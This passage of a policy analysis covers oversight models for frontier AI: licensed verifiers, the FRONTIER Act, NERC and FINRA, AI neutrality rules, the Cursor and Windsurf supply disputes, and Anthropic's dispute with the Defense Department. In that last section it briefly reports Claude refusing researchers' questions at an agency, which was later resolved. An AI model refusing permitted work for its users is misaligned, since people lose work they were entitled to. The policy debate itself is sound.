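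If a verifier thought a developer's safeguards inadequate but saw no imminent danger, it would have no duty to alert the secretary, and the developer could carry on. The attorney general could seek up to $1 million per violation per day from a company that broke its own framework or withheld records from its verifier. Breaching an emergency order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful breach would be a crime. If SecureBio had been GPT-6.2 Astra's licensed verifier when it tested the permissive early variant, it could have referred the matter to the secretary only by calling the danger present or impending. That is hard to claim about a model that is not yet on sale.

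The emergency power would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from improvised orders, but if the secretary ignored a referral, no other department could step in. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) made a stronger version of this complaint about Anthropic's draft, which he thought would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

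### The earlier draft and the state laws

The Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan published as a discussion draft in June 2026, would have applied verification more widely. Every large frontier developer would have had to hire a licensed verifier within a year of enactment and again every six months, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The director of CAISI could have ordered extra audits after an incident or a major change to a model. The draft also gave CAISI $100 million a year and shielded verifiers from liability, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. That shield would have weakened verifiers' incentive to report carefully. The draft gave no federal agency a veto over releases, so the FRONTIER Act's main addition is its emergency orders.

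Illinois's SB 315, enacted in 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire independent auditors but, unlike the federal draft, sets up no system for licensing those auditors. Developers therefore choose their own auditors, and no official first checks the auditors' skill or finances. Fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations.

California's legislators concentrated on the verifiers. As first drafted in 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. A developer with a certificate would have gained a defence against some lawsuits for injury or property damage. This would have given developers a reason to volunteer, but injured people would have had to overcome a certificate that they had no part in granting. AB 1405, a more modest bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed a public register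 of AI auditors and a way for people to report an auditor's misconduct. Ramzanali and Lenhart wrote in December 2026 that California would soon begin designating and overseeing verification organisations.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on frontier developers, and the summary names the Illinois law as a target. Anthropic's October draft would also have overridden state laws on these subjects. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked instead for federal minimum rules that states could exceed, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports. His outline would let either government agencies or licensed private bodies carry out compulsory tests. A federal minimum would let states set stricter requirements if federal supervisors were lax.

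### NERC and the power grid

On 14 August 2003, high-voltage lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees, and about fifty million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Investigators found that the Ohio utility FirstEnergy had broken voluntary reliability rules written by the industry's own association, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). In 2005 Congress made such rules compulsory and gave the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) authority over them, but left the drafting to the industry body.

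NERC writes a standard and puts it to a ballot in which power companies hold much of the vote. FERC then approves it or sends it back. FERC cannot rewrite the text, but it can order NERC to write a standard on a particular subject. NERC and its regional partners inspect companies and fine them. FERC can review the penalties and enforce the standards itself. The first mandatory standards took effect in 2007.

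The arrangement gave the public a binding rulebook written by people who understood the grid, but it has been slow when a rule would cost the industry money. In February 2011 cold weather knocked out power plants in Texas, and staff of FERC and NERC recommended that owners protect their equipment against freezing. NERC issued voluntary guidelines. Ten years later another freeze cut power to more than 4.5 million homes and businesses in Texas, and the state counted 246 deaths. A mandatory cold-weather standard took effect only in 2023, though FERC could have ordered one at any time between the two freezes. By 2010 FERC had also found that industry voters could block a standard it had demanded, and it told NERC to change its voting procedure.

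Christopher Covino, a policy adviser, recommended the NERC model for AI in an essay for CEPA, a Washington think tank. He thought developers might accept it as a lesser evil than direct regulation, and he wanted Congress to name a technically competent agency to oversee the body and to give civil society a say. He acknowledged that the electricity industry took decades to develop its system. An AI body would have to start without established rules, in an industry whose leading firms keep their methods secret from each other.

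Nuclear power offers a milder precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear companies created an institute whose members' experts inspect one another's plants. In *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a member of the institute's advisory board argued that such schemes work because companies expect the government to impose something worse if they fail. He doubted that Washington could still make that threat credibly to AI companies. A federal regulator has also had the power to shut down nuclear plants throughout the institute's existence.

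### FINRA and Hassabis's proposal

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that supervises American stockbrokers. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public must belong to it. FINRA writes rules, examines its members, fines them and can expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals from its decisions. Members' fees pay for most of FINRA's work.

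FINRA's record is mixed at best. Between 2003 and 2005, several sources warned its predecessor that the financier Allen Stanford was selling fraudulent certificates of deposit, but his scheme, worth about $7 billion, lasted until 2009. FINRA later gained the power to label high-risk brokers as "restricted". Kahn reports that it labeled none in the first year, although the consultancy SLCG had identified at least thirteen firms that seemed to deserve the label. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokers find an occasional fine of several million dollars cheaper than proper compliance. The SEC's supervision prevented none of this, and the SEC had itself failed to stop Stanford.

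In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI standards body modelled on FINRA in his essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The federal government would oversee the body, and the industry would provide most of its funding. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. The body would choose the benchmarks that determine which models count as "frontier", test those models, and work with federal laboratories on national security. At first, developers would submit their models voluntarily up to thirty days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if necessary.

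Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the plan, while Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). The administration was considering a similar body under the SEC, which Kahn describes as the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to such organisations. But Congress can give this role to other agencies, as it did when it gave FERC power over NERC, and the SEC has no particular knowledge of AI models.

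Critics disagreed about what kind of body it would be. Lina Khan, in *Slippery slop*, opposed handing regulation to AI companies, and cited Meta, which set up its own oversight schemes while hiding evidence that its products harmed children. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, first saw merit in the plan. By August, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he was calling it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and arguing that "self-regulatory" disguised a new government agency. Both criticisms have some force, because the plan would begin as something close to the industry-run regulation Khan opposed and later become something close to the government agency Sacks described.

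The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio identified the weak point when he asked for a clear timetable for moving from voluntary to compulsory tests. Hassabis would make testing compulsory when the protocol was "shown to be effective and robust", but he left open who would decide that. A board that depended on the laboratories for money and engineers could delay the decision for years. Gabriela Ramos, in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, worried more generally that companies would have too much influence over how the body was financed and run.

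A coordinated slowdown would also raise an antitrust problem, because competitors who agree to restrict output normally break the law. Amodei asked for a narrow exemption in September. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). An order from a public official would avoid much of this problem.

### Who pays the verifier

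Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would hire their own verifiers. Anthropic's draft would also let laboratories pay their evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That condition rules out paying for a favorable result, but a developer could still decline to renew a strict verifier's contract. Verifiers would face strong pressure to be lenient because the top tier might contain fewer than ten companies, so losing one client could cost a verifier a large part of its income. Arthur Andersen had a similar problem with Enron, which paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work in 2000.

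In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year trial there of ways to reduce the pressure on auditors to please the firms that hire them. For a randomly chosen group of factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a central fund and had some readings checked. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. Checking readings may not transfer well to AI, because judging a model's safeguards is far harder than measuring smoke, but random assignment and payment from a central fund could.

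NERC is already funded in a similar way, through charges that ultimately fall on electricity users. FERC approves its budget, so no power company can cut its funding by switching to another body. Congress could likewise charge developers a levy and have the under secretary assign the verifiers. The FRONTIER Act instead provides for an annual report by the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, on whether verifiers remain independent of the industry. If the report revealed a problem, Congress would have to act on it.

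### How much power private bodies may hold

The Constitution limits what a legislature can hand to a private body. In Carter v. Carter Coal Co. (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of miners and the larger coal producers fix hours and wages for the rest of the industry. Four years later, in Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins, it upheld a revised law under which industry boards proposed prices and a federal commission set them. Private bodies may therefore assist a public authority only if they remain subordinate to it.

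Recent cases have tested how much supervision a federal agency must have over a private regulator. In 2020 Congress let a private authority write safety and anti-doping rules for horse racing, which the Federal Trade Commission had to approve if they were consistent with the statute. A federal appeals court held in 2022 that the commission had too little control, and Congress responded by letting it change the rules. In 2024 the same court accepted the rulemaking but objected to the private authority's enforcement powers, while two other appeals courts upheld the law. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told all three courts to reconsider their decisions. Days earlier, in FCC v. Consumers' Research, it had upheld a telephone subsidy programme whose contributions a private company helps to calculate, because the Federal Communications Commission kept the final decision.

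FINRA has faced the same question. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC reviewed the expulsion. The judges were concerned that a private body could put a company out of business before the government could act.

The FRONTIER Act's verifiers look fairly safe under these rulings because they only examine and refer, while the secretary makes the finding that binds the developer. Hassabis's body would be more open to challenge once its tests became compulsory. If a failed test alone kept a model off the American market, the developer would have a strong argument that a public official should review the result first. That review would also give the public an official to hold responsible.

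### Which of the four conditions survive

The FRONTIER Act would meet the first condition of a public mandate, because Congress would have created the verifiers' role and the emergency power. Hassabis's body would not meet it during the voluntary phase unless Congress passed a law first. The FRONTIER Act would not meet the second condition, because developers could train and release models without anyone's approval while a verifier assessed their work. Hassabis's later, compulsory phase would meet it only in part, because a decision would come before release but not before training or internal use.

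The public would have some say in the standards. Anyone could comment on the rules for licensing verifiers and on the minimum requirements for frameworks, and developers would publish redacted audit reports. But each developer would still write its own framework, and outsiders could not comment to the verifier before it judged a particular model. According to its summary, the bill provides for publishing the compliance audit but not the verifier's continuing assessment.

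Review under the bill would mainly benefit developers. A company could contest an emergency order before an official and then a judge, but people who feared a model would have no similar way to challenge a verifier's decision that it was acceptable. Under electricity law, FERC may order NERC to write a new standard in response to a complaint, so outsiders can at least ask the public authority to act when the industry body has not. Congress could similarly let outsiders petition the under secretary to reopen a verifier's assessment, and require a published answer.

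## Common carriage: serving every lawful customer on equal terms

Common carriage governs whom a developer must serve once it sells a model to the public. English courts have placed a similar duty on innkeepers since at least the fourteenth century, and American legislators extended it to railways and telephone companies. Some advocates of common carriage for AI want to stop developers from cutting off customers who compete with them. Others object to developers forbidding lawful uses.

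### What telephone companies owed their customers

The Communications Act of 1934 put long-distance telephone companies under a new agency, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), while state commissions continued to supervise local calls. Congress took much of the Act's wording from its railway law of 1887.

Under the Act, a carrier must provide service to anyone who makes a reasonable request. AT&T could disconnect a customer for not paying, but it could not refuse a newspaper a line for criticising it. Since 1943 a carrier has also needed the FCC's permission to withdraw service from a community.

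The Act banned only "unjust or unreasonable" differences in price or treatment, so a carrier could charge businesses more than households. In 1976 the FCC used the ban to help companies that leased AT&T's private lines and resold the capacity, finding AT&T's restrictions on resale unlawful. Many companies that make AI applications are in a similar position, because they buy a model's output in bulk and resell it in a more useful form.

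Carriers also had to file their prices and conditions with the FCC and charge every customer accordingly. Filing exposed secret favours, but it also made promises outside the filed terms unenforceable. In AT&T v. Central Office Telephone (1998), the Supreme Court rejected a reseller's claim over services AT&T had promised but not delivered, because the promises were not in the filed terms. By then the FCC was ending the filing requirement for long-distance calls, partly because rivals could use one another's filings to coordinate prices. Published prices could also help AI companies coordinate, since a few large companies sell most access to AI models.

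The expectation that telephone companies would keep out of their customers' conversations came from the nature of the service, not from any clause of the 1934 Act. In 1976 a federal appeals court described a carrier's customers as people who "transmit intelligence of their own design and choosing". When Congress defined telecommunications in 1996, it limited the term to transmission that leaves the content unchanged.

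Carriers sometimes have to cut customers off because of what they use the line for. If the police notify a telephone company in writing that a customer is using a line for illegal gambling, federal law requires the company to disconnect it after reasonable notice to the customer. The company does not have to decide whether the calls were illegal, and the customer can ask a court to restore the line.

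### Net neutrality

In 2003 the legal scholar Tim Wu proposed a similar rule for the internet, which he called network neutrality. Broadband companies would carry all lawful traffic without favouring their own services or those of companies that paid them. Madison River, a small telephone company in North Carolina, had blocked internet calls that competed with its own phone service, and in 2005 it agreed to pay $15,000 and stop.

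The FCC's own classification of broadband had made it difficult for the agency to impose a general rule. A 1996 law distinguished "telecommunications services", which carry common carrier duties, from "information services", which do not, and in 2002 the FCC classified cable broadband as an information service. In 2010 a federal appeals court therefore overturned the FCC's order against Comcast, which had interfered with file sharing. Four years later the same court struck down most of the FCC's general rules for broadband companies because they treated the companies as common carriers while the FCC still classified them as providers of information services.

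In 2015 the FCC reclassified broadband and banned blocking, throttling (deliberately slowing traffic) and paid priority. A federal appeals court upheld the rules in 2016. A new majority at the FCC repealed them in 2017, and the same court largely upheld the repeal. In 2024, under another president, the FCC restored the rules in a three-to-two vote.

The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the FCC's net neutrality rules on 2 January 2025. Six months earlier, the Supreme Court had told judges to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. The Sixth Circuit concluded from the definitions in the Telecommunications Act of 1996 that broadband companies offer an information service, so the FCC could not impose carrier duties on them. California still has its own net neutrality law, which another appeals court declined to block in 2022.

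Opponents of the federal rules point out that widespread blocking did not follow the 2017 repeal. Supporters credit California's law and the threat of new federal rules for this. Both explanations fit the evidence.

The 1996 law defines an information service as a capability for "generating" or "transforming" information, among other things, and a language model does both. Under the ruling, the FCC therefore almost certainly could not make AI developers common carriers with its present powers. Congress would have to pass a statute, which would also be harder for the next administration to reverse than an FCC rule.

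### The AI Neutrality proposal

*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) includes a draft of such a statute. The paper divides the AI industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, foundation models (large general-purpose models) and applications. An application developer usually pays for access to another company's model through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. The developer then depends on a supplier that may sell a competing application.

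Ramzanali and Rajan report that Anthropic received 40 per cent of spending on API access, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent. The figures come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that is a major investor in Anthropic. Ramzanali and Rajan do not mention the investment. They also give the size of the market as $37 billion in 2025, but that Menlo figure includes what businesses spent on finished AI applications. In a footnote, they put spending on API access at $8.4 billion early that year.

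Menlo's market-share figures can support either side. OpenAI had about half the market at the end of 2023, so customers can evidently switch, and some investors argue that the threat of a better model restrains any leader. Ramzanali and Rajan answer that a series of short monopolies could be worse for application developers than a lasting one, because a company that leads for only a few months can use that time to take over the applications built on its model. They may be right about markets such as coding tools, where the leading model matters most, but they don't measure how much a short lead is worth.

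Their main example is Windsurf, a coding tool. In April 2025 it had annual recurring revenue of $100 million, and its default model was a version of Anthropic's Claude. On 5 May the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy it for $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it was ending API access to Claude models. A spokesperson cited limited capacity, and Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told a conference that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also had its own coding tool, Claude Code.

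Some of Windsurf's users left, but the company offered other models and survived. OpenAI's planned purchase of the company fell through, Google hired its chief executive, and another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest. The episode is better evidence of a supplier's power and motive than of lasting harm. In January 2026 Anthropic went further and stopped xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, from using Claude through another coding tool, Cursor. AT&T's restrictions on resale had given it similar control over its customers' customers.

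Ramzanali and Rajan model their general rule on the ban on discrimination in the 1934 Act. A provider could not unreasonably discriminate between "similarly situated" customers in price, speed, reliability or access to particular versions of a model. It could sell different levels of service at different prices, but Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI* explains that it could not discriminate between customers within a level. The draft statute also bans several specific practices:

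- forcing customers to buy an unrelated product along with the model;
- favouring affiliated companies when computing capacity is short;
- charging customers for switching to another model or using several at once;
- using an application's confidential business information to compete with it.

Providers would have to publish their prices, their policies on service quality and their grounds for refusing service. They would not need a regulator's approval for any of these, though telephone companies often did. The draft also lacks the 1934 Act's separate duty to serve on reasonable request, so a developer that refused all outside customers would probably comply.

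Ramzanali and Rajan want Congress to enact the rule because the Federal Trade Commission would face a lawsuit if it tried to impose the rule alone, antitrust cases are slow, and companies have little reason to adopt it voluntarily. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, note that European law already bans such discrimination by the largest digital platforms, although the European Commission decided not to extend that law to generative AI. Tom Wheeler chaired the FCC when it adopted the 2015 rules.

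The draft has two weaknesses that legislators could fix. It has no size threshold, so a start-up selling access to one small model would have the same duties as Google, although the argument for the rule rests on the power of three companies. Its exceptions are also badly worded. They let a provider refuse service to foreign adversaries, people under sanctions, and anyone the federal government has listed as a security risk. A final exception is meant to let providers act against fraud, crime and security threats. But the exceptions are written as a list of things the section does not require a provider to do, so read literally, this one excuses a provider from protecting against fraud and gives it no right to refuse a fraudster.

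### OpenAI, SpaceX and Cursor

A second dispute in 2026 centred on Cursor. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February, agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion to gain a coding tool that could compete with products such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The purchase closed on 14 August.

Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would end its contract to supply Cursor with models. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service, because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated the terms too. SpaceX now owned both Twitter and xAI. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI set the cutoff for 12 November, the maximum notice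 the contract provided, and would supply no future models in the meantime, including Astra.

OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the outcome. *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, argued that the withdrawal strengthened Codex. Developers could still have used OpenAI's models inside Cursor with their own API accounts.

The cutoff never took effect, because OpenAI extended access when the deadline arrived. On 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement that kept OpenAI's models in the tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*, reports that the deal includes stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their output. OpenAI was therefore probably worried that SpaceX would train its own models on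 that output. Clubic's French report, *OpenAI fait volte-face*, notes that OpenAI did not explain why it changed its mind.

Under the draft statute, the answer would depend on which part of OpenAI's conduct a court examined.

| What OpenAI did or might have done | Likely result | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| End supply because SpaceX sells a rival coding tool | Forbidden | Proof of motive |
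| End supply because SpaceX's companies had broken earlier contracts | Uncertain | Whether past breaches put SpaceX in a different situation from other customers |
| Keep supplying old models but withhold Astra | Forbidden unless OpenAI had a valid ground | Whether the same breaches justify it |
| Leave developers to use their own accounts at standard prices | Uncertain | Whether other coding tools received better terms |
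| Give 76 days' notice | Allowed | The draft has no rule on notice |

The second row would decide the case. Ordinary carriers may refuse a customer who has abused the service, so OpenAI would have had a respectable argument. Anthropic, by contrast, said it dropped Windsurf because of who was expected to own it. But Cursor itself had been a customer for nearly four years, and OpenAI did not accuse it of any breach. A court could reasonably have asked OpenAI to try stricter contract terms first, and the December agreement suggests that such terms were available.

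Under the statute, someone outside OpenAI would have considered its reasons. Instead, the companies settled privately, and outsiders do not know what protections they agreed on or whether smaller coding companies could get the same deal. A duty to publish prices would reveal some of this, but it would be hard to combine with custom contracts like those OpenAI uses for large partners.

### The Defense Department's demand for "all lawful purposes"

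The argument that a developer should not veto lawful uses was central to a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The Department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Talks collapsed last winter.

On 27 February and 3 March 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it. Hegseth's department relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (2026) filed a brief supporting Anthropic, joined by groups that often disagree on regulation, including the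 Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Cato Institute.

Anthropic won the first case. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026), Judge Rita Lin called the government's record "slim". She found that the designation under one statute was invalid and that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for its public statements.

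On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the first statute concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers the same kinds of risk from "any person". The majority concluded that the Department was reacting to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not punishing its speech. The Department had skipped a procedure the statute required before acting, but the judges held the error harmless.

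According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case.

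The Department argues that soldiers need to know a tool will work. Emil Michael, its technology chief, complained in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a blog post relaying a CNBC interview. He asked who would be in the Department's supply chain besides weapons developers. Thayer's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. Another argument is that voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but not Anthropic's chief executive.

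One argument for Anthropic's position is that a model's makers may know better than its buyers when it is too unreliable to choose targets. A limit to lawful uses also protects people less than it seems to. The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive requiring commanders to exercise appropriate human judgment over autonomous weapons. American agencies have bought Americans' location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, because Congress has not clearly forbidden it. In both areas, a right to all lawful uses would largely let the agency using the model set its own limits.

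Neither side asked a court to declare Anthropic a common carrier. The government excluded the company, whereas common-carrier status would have required it to sell. A telephone company could not have refused the Army a line because it opposed a war. But a company forced to supply a model that helps select targets takes a larger part in an attack than one that supplies a telephone line. Congress could settle the two disputed uses by law, and its decision would have a better claim to a public mandate than a term in Anthropic's contract or an order from Hegseth.

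### Refusing dangerous customers

A common carrier may not refuse lawful customers, but regulators and the public expect AI developers to refuse dangerous ones. OpenAI does this when it restricts Astra's hacking functions.

Requiring service for every lawful use works badly for AI because much dangerous help is legal to give and legal to ask for. A laboratory technician who asks how to make a virus spread more easily between cells has probably broken no law, and neither has a stranger who asks the same question for a worse purpose. The developer rarely knows the purpose behind a request, and if it has to wait until someone commits a crime, refusing will be too late to help.

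The alternative is a safety exception, as Ramzanali and Rajan propose. If the exception is broad, developers will use it to hide commercial motives. OpenAI's notice to Cursor mentioned safety, but OpenAI's rivalry with SpaceX would have been a sufficient reason on its own. If the exception is narrow, a developer may have to serve a customer it distrusts until it can prove a threat. An exception based on government lists is also risky, because officials can label an American company a security risk over a contract dispute, as the Anthropic case shows. If OpenAI then dropped that company as a customer, the neutrality rule might not protect the company.

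Railways faced a similar problem with chlorine, which cities use to purify water. In 2005 a train crash in Graniteville, South Carolina, released chlorine that killed nine people. Railways would have preferred not to carry it, but in 2009 the federal railway regulator ruled that Union Pacific had to quote a price for hauling it. Federal safety agencies set the standards for tank cars, routes and handling, and a railway must carry a shipment that meets them, so public officials rather than the railway decide which risks are acceptable. Railways have long complained that they remain liable for accidents with cargo they may not reject.

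AI regulators could adopt this division of work. They would publish a list of restricted capabilities, such as advanced hacking or work on dangerous pathogens, and state who qualifies for each. OpenAI would check that an applicant was, say, an established security firm, and would then have to treat it like every other qualified firm. For capabilities outside the list, the duty to serve would apply in full. Because an AI-assisted attack can take minutes, developers would also need a right to suspend a customer immediately on suspicion. The customer would get a written reason and a quick appeal.

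Regulators had decades to write rules for chlorine, a well-understood chemical, but each new model may have abilities that nobody has listed. Until the regulator catches up, it is safer to let the developer's judgment override the duty to serve, because a wrongly refused customer loses time and money, which a court can compensate, while a wrongly served one might cause many deaths. This would leave developers with the most discretion over their newest models, where their commercial interest in choosing customers is also strongest. A lawful-use test or a safety exception therefore cannot settle the conflict alone, and regulators would also have to keep the list of abilities up to date.

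### Platforms as carriers and the speech of a model

Duties to carry other people's content also raise free speech questions. In April 2021, when the Supreme Court disposed of a case about President Trump's blocking of critics on Twitter, Justice Clarence Thomas suggested in a solo concurrence that large digital platforms resemble common carriers because they hold themselves out to the public, carry other people's messages, and are so large that users find it hard to go elsewhere. He compared their networks to a telephone company's wires. Since governments have long limited carriers' right to exclude people, he thought legislatures might be able to do the same with platforms without violating the First Amendment.

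Texas passed a law that year describing the largest social media platforms as common carriers and forbidding them to remove posts because of their viewpoint. Florida passed a related law. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024) the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered the laws' full range of applications. As guidance for those courts, Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a company such as Facebook is expressing itself when it selects and orders posts for its main feed, and that a state may not interfere just to achieve what it considers a better balance of views. Thomas, who agreed only with the result, still thought the common carrier argument deserved attention.

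The argument for common carriage is weaker for a language model than for a social network. Twitter carries messages that its users wrote, whereas a model composes its answers. Its developer trains it to prefer some answers, adopt a certain tone and refuse certain requests. If arranging other people's posts is expression, writing the text seems to be expression too, and a law requiring Anthropic to make Claude express particular views would face a serious challenge.

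The Supreme Court majority left open whether the First Amendment protects feeds that respond only to how users behave. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves decisions to an AI tool. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined at that early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. To claim First Amendment protection, a developer may have to show that its staff deliberately chose the kind of answer at issue.

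A duty to sell access on equal terms is more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge. In Rumsfeld v. FAIR (2006) the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that withheld federal money from universities whose law schools did not give military recruiters the same access as other employers. The Court held that the law regulated conduct rather than speech, since the schools remained free to criticise the military. By the same reasoning, Congress could probably require OpenAI to supply Cursor on the terms it gives other coding tools.

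A rule about access also regulates speech if a model's refusal to answer counts as a refusal to serve. The Washington appeals court came close to treating it that way in the Anthropic case, when it accepted that Anthropic's training of Claude could itself limit military operations, even if the company could not alter the model after delivery. A common carrier law that took this approach would give officials a reason to demand that developers change how they train their models.

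### What a developer would still decide

If the line were clearly drawn at access, common carriage would stop developers from choosing their customers and remove most of their freedom to favour their own applications. A customer who was cut off could take the developer to an agency or a court, which could order it to restore service. Under Ramzanali and Rajan's rule, OpenAI might break the law if it gave Codex a new model weeks before selling it to competing tools. Structural separation would address that conflict of interest more directly, by forbidding OpenAI to own both the model and Codex.

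The developer would still decide whether and how to train a model, and whether to offer it to anyone. A neutrality rule would not stop it from releasing a dangerous model, as long as it offered the model to every customer on equal terms.

The duty may encourage riskier releases. A staged launch like GPT-5.6's treats customers unequally, so a strict rule would push a developer to launch to everyone at once or keep the model to itself. Congress could allow staged launches if the developer published the criteria for early access.

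Common carriage mainly gives a say to customers and would-be customers. A company that loses access can complain and be heard, but a person who fears what the model might do in other hands has no claim under an equal-service law. Even customers get little protection on price, since a developer that overcharges everyone equally has not discriminated.

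## Price, profit and ownership rules from electricity regulation

Electricity law deals directly with overcharging. In most American states, a commission decides what a power company may charge, how much profit it may earn on its investments and, often, which power plants it may build.

### The bargain of 1907

In the 1890s American power, gas and streetcar companies operated under franchises, which gave them city council permission to use the streets. Ranney's *Taming the jungle of public utilities* describes how this went wrong in Milwaukee. After a depression began in 1893, most utilities raised prices and cut service. Henry Clay Payne, who ran the city's streetcar and lighting company and was a leading state Republican, raised fares. When the council raised his company's taxes in response, he persuaded a court to block the increase. In 1900 he won a thirty-year extension of his franchise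 for modest concessions, despite loud public protest.

Robert La Follette made utility regulation part of his campaign for governor, and the public remained angry after he was elected. Payne and other executives eventually decided to support state regulation because cities might treat them worse. The economist John Commons prepared the law that Wisconsin passed in 1907, which gave the state railroad commission power to hold utilities to "reasonable" rates. Legislators feared that a compulsory law would be unconstitutional, so they offered a certificate, which usually granted a local monopoly, to any company that accepted the commission's control. Almost all of them accepted. According to a history published by the Cato Institute, the commission also controlled new capacity and the company's sale of securities, and a city could end a franchise by buying the company's plant.

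Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago Edison and led the industry's trade association, had proposed similar terms nine years earlier. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *1898's Historic Speech* reprints his main points. He argued that competition frightened investors and so made capital too expensive for power companies. He wanted one company to have exclusive control of each territory, with public bodies fixing its charges at "cost plus a reasonable profit". A safer monopoly, he reasoned, could borrow at lower interest and sell cheaper electricity. Insull "fought hard and effectively for state regulation" (McDonald, 1958, *Samuel Insull and the Movement for State Utility Regulatory Commissions*). His argument served his own interests but was also sound economics, because a second set of power lines down the same street costs about as much as the first and customers pay for both.

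Under this bargain, the company gets an exclusive territory and must serve everyone in it at prices the commission sets. Investor-owned companies still deliver about 70 per cent of American electricity on these terms, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *Rate of Return Equals Cost of Capital* (2025).

### A rate case for an AI developer

A commission sets a utility's prices in a proceeding called a rate case. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2025), in *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*, describe how it works:

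1. The company files its planned spending, typically for the next three to five years.
2. The commission chooses a "test year", a twelve-month period in the past or future, and bases prices on that year's costs until the next case.
3. It removes costs that it considers imprudent. Fuel and wages are fairly easy to check, and investments are harder.
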